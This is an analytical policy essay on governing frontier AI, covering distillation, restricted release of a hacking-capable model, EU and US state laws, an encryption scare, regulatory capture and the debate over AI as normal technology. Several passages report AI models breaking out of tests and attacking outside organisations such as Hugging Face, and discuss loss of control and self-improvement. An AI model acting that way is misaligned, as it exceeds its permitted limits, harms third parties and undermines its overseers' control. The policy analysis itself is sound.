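One way to catch up with a stronger model is to train on its outputs, a method called distillation. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer needs one or more accounts with access to the stronger model, but not its weights. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, call hostile distillation "profoundly difficult to stop". One reason is presumably that each question can look like ordinary use.

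On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competitors. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

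None of these people is neutral, and none gave a measurement, but the lags offer some indirect evidence. If Chinese developers relied mostly on distillation, they should be furthest behind on skills that American models refuse to demonstrate, such as hacking. Kimi K3 was only about three months behind on Raschka's general index, but *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% on a British and American hacking test, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. This fits the American official's view, but the gap could also exist because hacking is harder to learn or because Moonshot put less effort into it.

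If distillation is the main way rivals catch up, keeping a model private also delays copies of it, because rivals can't distil a model they can't query. Secrecy would add less to the buffer if Chinese developers could build an equivalent model by themselves.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic deliberately held back its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it judged the model too good at hacking. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations, including Apple, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, to find and fix flaws in their software.

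The danger was at least partly real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. AISI counted Mythos' results among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. But it said the same of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and dates both models to April, so Anthropic did not have the capability to itself for long.

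Anthropic's restriction lasted about two months. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Ordinary customers therefore got most of the model's capabilities, but not necessarily the ones that had worried Anthropic.

Those safeguards could not bind other developers. In July, AISI cautioned that the lag it had measured did not predict whether open-weight models would match the spring's jumps in capability. By November, one open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had matched them. AISI found that it performed about as well on three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, the version of Anthropic's June model for approved users, although neither completed the hardest network. If Mythos 5 was at least as capable as the preview, an open-weight model reached this level of hacking about seven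 months after Anthropic announced the preview.

Moonshot also had some influence over this. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company cut hacking data before it published the weights. Either the cut had little effect, or the model would otherwise have been even better at hacking. Governments had less influence. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August that the White House's voluntary reviews covered certain closed frontier models but apparently no open ones. Because the reviews apply only to frontier models, a fixed capability can spread through other models without ever being reviewed.

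Critics of Glasswing mostly objected to who was left out. Ee and Kraprayoon, who had proposed a similar coalition in 2025, note that the first members were mainly large American firms, while many hospitals, utilities and port authorities lack the staff and money to use such a model even with access. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, call the project important but insufficient because restricting access gains a few months at most.

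A hospital can benefit from Anthropic's Mythos without having access to it. If Apple or the Linux developers use it to find and fix a flaw, everyone who uses their software can get the fix. A few well-chosen partners can therefore protect many organisations that would otherwise have to find the flaws themselves.

### How much of the buffer can defenders use?

What a particular organisation gets out of the buffer is

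useful time = buffer − time to develop a defence − time to install it

If, purely for illustration, a software supplier needs three of the seven months in the Mythos case to find and fix a flaw, a firm that installs updates within a month has three months to spare. A firm that updates once a year could be exposed for eight months. Persuading Moonshot to wait another three months would still leave that firm exposed for up to five, while updating monthly would prevent the exposure entirely.

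The Firefox result makes matters worse for slow firms. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and AI can now use that to build an attack for about $1,000. When a supplier publishes a fix, it can therefore end the buffer early for firms that have not installed it.

Nothing in the Mythos case depended on how many ordinary firms were using AI. Anthropic chose the April and June dates, Moonshot chose the November date, and falling costs helped make Moonshot's model possible. Revenue from customers might shift these dates slightly, but it would affect leading developers and their followers alike. Slow adoption matters because defenders do not control how long a capability takes to spread, and they lose part of that time when they are slow to take up new tools and fixes.

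In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that overstretched incident responders in October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released. He sees this partly as the system working, because more people were trying to patch the internet. Open-weight models can help them. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. But Hugging Face is an AI company, and few hospitals could have done the same at short notice.

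Toner does not promise that the buffer will be long enough. Someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving hardly any warning. Several new threats could also arrive at once.

She also limits her argument to misuse by people and excludes the risk that developers lose control of an AI system. She writes that societies have long experience of adapting to people misusing dangerous tools, but none with machines more capable than people. The buffer would also be little help against loss of control, because it is only the time a capability takes to spread beyond its developer.

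## Does having only a few frontier developers make AI easier or harder to govern?

Because the adaptation buffer is little help against loss of control, governments also need rules for the developers themselves. Frontier developers are few enough that regulators can find and watch them fairly easily, but making them change their behavior is harder. And when only a few companies and officials are involved, the public may never learn what they agreed.

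### Which companies do the laws cover?

Regulators can examine each company closely if they oversee only a few. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, had 38 people on its AI safety team in July (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). That team could assign about six people to each of six developers, but if it had to oversee 6,000 hospitals and banks, each person would be responsible for about 158 of them.

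The laws identify frontier developers mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. A common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the word fragments in its training data. A developer usually knows both before training starts, so it can tell in advance whether a model will cross a legal threshold. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, puts the training data of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens. With that much data, a model with one billion parameters takes about 10^23 operations, one with 110 billion takes about 10^25, and one with 1.1 trillion takes about 10^26. (Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and then only those count.)

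The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model trained with more than 10^23 operations normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than expected for its compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. Developers of models with systemic risk, including those who release the weights openly, must test the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

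The Commission has had three main powers to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Article 92 of the Act lets it demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to evaluate it. Article 93 lets it ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or recall the model. Article 101 lets it fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, withholding information or refusing access.

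California relies more on disclosure. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that every developer of such a model must publish a report on it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Brookings describes the approach as a way to build evidence for later regulation.

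New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) says that lawmakers agreed to replace an earlier test, based on the cost of computing, with California's $500 million revenue threshold. New York's law goes further in some ways. It creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's powers to write and enforce rules as broad. Developers also have only 72 hours to report an incident, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

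| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Models covered | Over 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who has the most duties | Every developer of such a model | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
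| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation, possibly more for repeats |

Accounts of New York's maximum fine differ. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* mentions a cap of $1 million per violation, while the governor's office announced fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Either amount is small for a frontier developer. By comparison, the European maximum for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million.

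The federal government opposes state laws like these but does not seem to have overridden them so far. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. But an executive order can't override a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act three months after the order, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) confirms that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

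### What happened when AI threatened encryption?

In 2026 the US government had to deal with a danger from frontier AI that only a few companies knew about. Anthropic and OpenAI had each discovered, during tests of models they had not yet released, that part of the mathematics behind internet encryption was weaker than people had thought. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly told the government. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Google made similar disclosures to a lesser extent, and that private talks had been going on since the summer. The companies believed they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, though they had not done so.

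The *New York Times* reported on 3 December that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's code-making and code-breaking agency, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The NSA made the request some weeks before the story, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). On 2 December, the NSA publicly called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption based on different mathematics. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, issued a statement supporting the move the same day, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026).

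The two laboratories cooperated by consulting officials about what to disclose and when, restricting access to their findings and keeping their methods secret. They also said they were strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. But they did not announce a pause in their statement, and they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

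VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the laboratories paused. The NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). VandeHei attributes the request to the Trump administration, so it may have come from another part of the government.

This is good evidence that a government can reach a few developers easily, but weak evidence that they will obey it. Most of the steps they took also served their own interests, since neither company would want its model known for breaking into online banking. A pause would have been a bigger sacrifice, and nobody has confirmed that one took place.

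The companies are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't work out how quickly the government responded. But the government had only two or three companies to talk to, whereas replacing old encryption requires every organisation that uses it to act. Even Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027.

### What regulators can see

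Having few frontier developers makes it easier to work out who is responsible for an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue initially assumed that a leading AI laboratory was behind the attack because it was so sophisticated, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Sophistication will become a less useful clue as open-weight models acquire the same skills.

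However, regulators depend on the developers for most of what they know. A health ministry can learn how hospitals use AI by surveying a thousand of them, and a few false answers will hardly change the result. Sampling doesn't work with five frontier developers. If one of them hides a dangerous model, regulators won't find it in the records of the other four.

In the months before its new powers took effect, the European AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. After models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside organisations in the summer, both companies voluntarily handed over documents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy,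 said such requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

Developers have more reason to cooperate now that the Commission can fine them for refusing access or giving misleading answers. Reporting deadlines could also help. OpenAI took at least four weeks after documenting the Medicare breach to email the Australian agency, far longer than a 72-hour deadline would have allowed. New York's reporting rule might not have applied even if it had been in force, because the breach apparently injured nobody and so may not have counted as a critical incident. The report would also have gone to New York officials, who would then have had to warn Australia.

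Compute thresholds made most sense when developers improved models mainly through pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Caputo argued in early 2025 that companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. That extra computing happens when people use the model, so it doesn't count towards a training threshold. A model below the threshold could therefore outperform one above it.

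Caputo acknowledges that the EU's AI Act is somewhat flexible. It counts "cumulative" training compute, which can include later stages of training, and the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities. California's definition explicitly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But none of this covers longer reasoning after training, and designation works only if officials already know that a model deserves attention.

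European rules on modified models leave another gap. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations and another uses 9 × 10^24 to make it better at hacking. The second company has used 30% of the original compute, so it normally wouldn't have a provider's duties, even if its changes made the model dangerous.

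These gaps matter less for the leading companies than for smaller developers, whose models could catch up without attracting attention. Caputo worried that the end of the pretraining era would bring many more frontier developers, making it harder for regulators to know whom to watch. So far, only a handful of companies with enormous computing bills are at the frontier, and officials would know who they are without any threshold.

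Revenue thresholds can also miss a developer when adoption is slow. A company that spends billions of dollars of investors' money on a powerful model but has few customers could stay below $500 million in revenue, which would exempt it from California's and New York's most demanding duties. The slower ordinary firms are to buy AI, the longer the exemption could last. This is mainly a concern about newcomers, because most of today's leading developers earn well over $500 million.

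Overall, monitoring is easier with few developers, and officials can do it without waiting for ordinary firms to adopt AI. But they need legal access to the models and enough expert staff to use that access. The European Commission has asked for 38 more people for the AI Office, which now has 145, but the request depends on the EU's 2027 budget.

### Can regulators make a developer stop?

The first serious test of the European rules concerns what companies do before they release a model. The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's attacks, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open in December or slip to January. Publicly, the Commission says only that it has requested information and is assessing the replies.

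Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) examines the Act's two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. In Pistillo's reading, the Act covers a model that a company uses internally, unless the model serves only scientific research, but it probably doesn't cover testing before that use.

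On that reading, the Act would cover a model that a developer uses to run its personnel department, but perhaps not one that breaks out of a test. Some lawyers therefore doubt that the Commission can act on the summer's attacks, which happened during tests. But the Commission can point to the Act's requirement that developers of models with systemic risk manage that risk throughout a model's life, including its development before release. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

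The Commission's guidelines also treat some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example when that use is essential to a service the company sells. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The question matters because internal use can last a long time. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available within OpenAI for six months before its public release. The problem comes from how the Act is drafted, not from having few developers. SB 53, by contrast, expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

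Enforcement is slow even when the law is clear. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, so a formal investigation would begin about five months later at the earliest. Before imposing a fine, the European Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company's response, and the Court of Justice can then reduce or cancel the fine. These steps all add to the time rule-making takes. California's law took effect only about three months after the governor signed it, but it requires much less of developers.

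The NSA could move faster partly because it made a request, while the Commission is building a case. A request needs no proof or hearing, but a company can ignore it.

Even a regulator with a strong case may hesitate to use its powers against such an important developer. Closing one unsafe clinic out of 6,000 affects only its patients, but withdrawing one of the few leading models from Europe would affect all its users there and probably anger the developer's home government. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

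Slow adoption makes withdrawing a model less disruptive for now, since most firms could still do without their AI tools. An order to withdraw one would become harder to justify once hospitals and banks could not run without it.

Developers could also agree to restrain themselves, which is easier to arrange among four companies than among 400. A developer that pauses alone loses customers to its rivals, so each may be willing to pause only if the others do. But an agreement among competitors to hold back their products closely resembles a cartel.

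In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

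The risk of being sued could discourage companies from joint safety work, even though the lawsuit doesn't show that such work is illegal. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Regulators could tell companies which conversations are legally safe, such as warning one another about a flaw, without allowing them to agree on release dates. A government can also avoid the problem by imposing the same legal duty on every developer, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring with one another.

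No single government can regulate frontier developers for the whole world. The EU's AI Act covers any developer that puts its model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and most of the companies it covers are not European. That gives the EU leverage over companies that want European customers, but much less over a Chinese developer that publishes its weights and is willing to do without those customers. Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a developer to recall a model, but nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

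China's government could presumably reach Moonshot as easily as Washington reached Anthropic and OpenAI. Few countries have frontier developers, so an agreement between two or three governments might cover almost all of these companies. There is little sign of such an agreement yet. The Next Web reports that 29 countries joined a Chinese-led organisation for cooperation on AI in July, but says its plans contain few specifics.

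Having few developers helps enforcement less than it helps monitoring. A regulator knows where to send an order, and a large developer can't easily disappear or claim it lacks the staff to comply. But the regulator needs a law that covers the conduct, and it has to be willing to confront a company that has good lawyers and often the backing of a powerful government. Even then, it can enforce its rules only until similar capabilities reach developers beyond its control.

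### Who answers to the public?

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is a greater danger when that industry is concentrated. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a rule would cost an industry $1 billion and a lobbying campaign that would certainly defeat it costs $10 million. Five equal developers would each lose $200 million, so any one of them would gain by paying for the whole campaign. If a million small firms shared the same cost equally, each would lose $1,000, and none would pay for the campaign alone.

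Frontier developers have influenced the rules that now apply to them, partly because they were the first to write any. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and nine others had published safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California then made such policies a legal requirement, but its law leaves much of their content to the company. Only eight of the 12 policies METR examined set out conditions for halting a model's development, and a law that holds a company to its own policy can't make it halt development if the policy includes no such conditions.

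Legislators may have borrowed from developers because nobody else knew how to test these models, so the borrowing doesn't prove regulatory capture. A published policy also at least lets outsiders compare companies. New York's law is similarly hard to interpret. Its final version reduced the penalties, but the governor's stated objection to the original was that its broad duties lacked "adequate specificity", so the changes could have been a favour to the industry or just better drafting.

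Developers' ownership structures also give the public little influence. The structure in Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public is an extreme case. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote, so the seven co-founders, who hold it through their own company, can outvote all other shareholders combined.

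The founders lose this control only once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. The arrangement has a reasonable safety argument behind it, because investors who want faster growth can't force the company to release a model it considers dangerous. But nobody outside the company can remove the founders if they make a bad decision. The Trust's powers can change, so it is not a firm guarantee either. Anthropic still has to obey the law whoever controls it, so the arrangement makes public rules more important.

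Governments may also use their leverage over a few developers for purposes other than safety. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to national security.

The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic requested a rehearing. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert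 Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Yet safety rules often depend on that ability. In July, two members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act that would require developers to be able to slow or shut down models that cost at least $100 million to train. The law could then require a developer to keep the kind of control that the Pentagon treats as a danger.

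When there are only a few frontier developers and the government punishes one for limiting how the military may use its model, the others will notice, and the public could lose that safeguard across most of the industry. But a company as large as Anthropic can afford to fight the government in two courts at once, which few small firms could do.

The public at least knows about this dispute, because it went to court. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people realise and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and considers the government's work on the encryption problem smart and proactive. Secrecy may well have been justified in that case, since publishing the weaknesses could have helped attackers. But if officials block a model for a bad reason,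 or let a dangerous one through as a favour, voters have no way to find out. Private regulation like this is practical when there are few developers, because officials can settle matters in a few conversations without writing a general rule.

In Europe, elected politicians also complain that they are not kept informed. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, objected that "we learned of it from a corporate blog." However, an unsigned report, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official saying that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public. If both are right, the developers informed the Commission, but nobody informed the legislator who is supposed to oversee it.

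Having few developers is therefore mostly a disadvantage for democratic accountability. Published rules and court cases can offset some of it, but routine reporting may not. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, California's law provides for public reports that combine and anonymise information about safety incidents. That would work well for thousands of hospitals, but with only a few large developers, readers could easily guess which company a detailed report was about. The public might learn almost nothing from a report vague enough to protect the companies.

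## When does slow adoption give regulators more time?

Slow adoption gives regulators more time when a harm grows with the number of firms using AI and is already visible among the first users. Narayanan and Kapoor think this describes most of the risks that matter, because they expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to adjust, especially where mistakes are dangerous. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman also favour gradual adoption, but their mathematical model suggests that private firms will adopt AI too quickly without regulation.

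### Why the riskiest uses may come last

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor find limits at every stage between a new method and its effects. Developers can't perfect a system for risky real-world tasks the way they would for a game. The program AlphaZero learned by playing games against itself for a few hours, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because each round of testing put people at risk. Firms then have to supply knowledge that nobody has written down, and their staff have to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

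Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays in adoption where mistakes do the most damage. In earlier work, they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to inform decisions about individuals, such as by predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models. One reason for the delays is that it is hard to foresee how a complex model will fail. Another is the law, since the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) supervises medical devices whether or not they contain AI, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses.

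Existing rules increase usable time because they slow risky adoption, which delays lock-in, and because an agency with the necessary powers already exists, which shortens rule-making. For example, after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge in which automated trading may have played a part, regulators added circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far.

American adoption figures give this argument mixed support. Finance is heavily regulated, yet its firms are much more likely than manufacturers to use AI. But the figures don't distinguish a bank that uses AI to draft emails from one that lets it approve loans. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, called AI "still a rounding error in everyday life" as late as September.

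### Resilience before restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, a term they take from the scholars Marchant and Stevens for a system's capacity to deal with harm. Governments would fund research on how people actually misuse AI, require reports of failures, protect whistleblowers and help software makers find their own flaws. These measures should be useful however powerful AI becomes. Others, such as encouraging open models, are riskier. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue these cautiously, but admit that such measures could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

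As the reviewer in Jotwell notes, this argument leaves room for laws on harms that AI causes now, such as deepfakes. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly oppose *nonproliferation*, meaning attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI. One of their reasons is that a model often lacks information about how its answers will be used. A marketer and a fraudster may make the same request for a persuasive email, but an email filter can catch the fraud whoever wrote it.

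They also object to relying on a single barrier. Suppose that restricting access to a model stops 90% of attacks, while three separate defences each stop 70%. The restriction lets through 10% of attacks, but only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% get past all three defences. The advantage shrinks if an attacker who can beat one defence can usually beat the others, as a skilled one often can. A government that used both approaches would let through only 0.27%, so the case against restriction has to rest largely on its drawbacks.

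### What makes an intervention "extraordinary"?

That drawback was the subject of an exchange with the journalist Derek Thompson in May 2026. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) praised the original essay and accepted that the economy still looked normal, with average growth and unemployment under 5%. But he worried about what would follow if AI began to improve itself, which the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thought had a 60% chance of happening by 2028. Thompson concluded that AI was not normal, and implied that the government should be able to stop companies from selling systems it considers too dangerous.

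Kapoor and Narayanan replied, again for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that Thompson had not said what such "extraordinary" regulation would involve. By their definition, an intervention is more extraordinary if it restricts an activity because of anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration. The more of these features it has, the better its justification needs to be.

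By this test, California's law on frontier developers is fairly ordinary. It anticipates catastrophes that have not happened, but the legislature passed it and it mostly requires disclosure. VandeHei reported on private government reviews of unreleased models, and those reviews seem to have all three features.

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that governments have overreacted to new technology before. The first draft of a 1995 US Senate bill would have made it a crime to publish any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The federal government also tried to restrict encryption, which later made online banking and shopping possible. But they also note that Americans accepted more government surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

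Most importantly, they concede that the United States is bad at building resilience. Building it requires legislators to provide money and many agencies to cooperate, while restricting a few companies may take only an order from the president. As of May, they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as auditing and legal protection for safety researchers. They warned that governments that neglected resilience would be forced to take extraordinary measures.

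VandeHei reported that the Trump administration had rejected or pulled back several models, apparently by December. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still called resilience the most neglected defence in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. By their account, then, slow adoption had given the American government time that it mostly did not use.

### What the critics dispute

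*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users determine the pace of adoption, and that the hospitals and courts in Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay are among the most cautious. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These users did not have to wait for an institution, such as a hospital, to approve a purchase.

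Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that access and occasional use are poor measures of diffusion. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. They add that even in risky professions, most tasks are mundane. The surveys of American firms support them on how deeply AI is used. But the critics are right that staff start using AI without waiting for their employers, as the Australian infrastructure operators found.

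A more damaging objection is that AI developers face few of these barriers. They are lightly regulated, skilled at using AI and quick to adopt their own latest models. The AI Futures Project expects this to speed up research until AI becomes capable enough to overcome the other limits.

Narayanan and Kapoor originally treated self-improvement as a side issue because many limits on AI's power lie outside the technology. However, they conceded in a footnote to their guide that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) explicitly said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement. This is a large exception now that Claude leads part of Anthropic's own research. The argument remains strong for harms that depend on adoption by ordinary firms, but it is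 much weaker for harms from frontier AI.

The two sides also disagree about how to treat uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They expect a badly behaved system to fail at low-stakes work long before anyone trusts it with higher-stakes work. The AI Futures Project argues that uncertainty is not a reason to act as if something is safe. It compares Narayanan and Kapoor's position to that of some people in early March 2020, who thought a global Covid pandemic was too uncertain to worry about.

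In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing, before any customer could reject them. This weakened the idea that low-stakes work would filter out dangerous systems. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for resilience is a better reply, because stronger cyber defences would help against a misaligned model as well as a human attacker.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, and only weak evidence about the technology they are adopting. Electricity may therefore be the wrong comparison for something that can replace human thought. But the critique accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about diffusion. This concession matters a lot for the timing of rules, because the speed of institutions largely determines when harms from adoption become hard to reverse.

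### A model of when to wait

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that adoption will be slow. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how slow it should be.

Their model economy has many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or switch to a new one. The new technology improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If a disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers continuing damage, and some find they can't switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's quality, on the reasoning that a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it.

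Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives at a rate of λ a year, regardless of how many sectors have adopted. Each quiet year is therefore mildly good news. If the initial probability of a disaster is μ₀, Bayes's rule gives its probability after t quiet years as

μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀)

In their example, the probability starts at 20% and λ is 0.05. It falls to 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40.

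A sector should switch once the gain from using the new technology now exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it:

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − g_N)]

N and O are the qualities of the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, δ is the damage it would do there, η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. The left side is the current gain from switching. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster arrives and the sector cannot switch back. The term in brackets is the loss if that happens, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which the new technology's damage exceeds its output.

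Optimal adoption is gradual because the potential for harm, δ, varies between sectors. Sectors with low δ should adopt first. As years pass without a disaster and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows, adoption becomes optimal in more dangerous sectors too. Delaying adoption in those sectors lets them stay with the old technology if a disaster happens.

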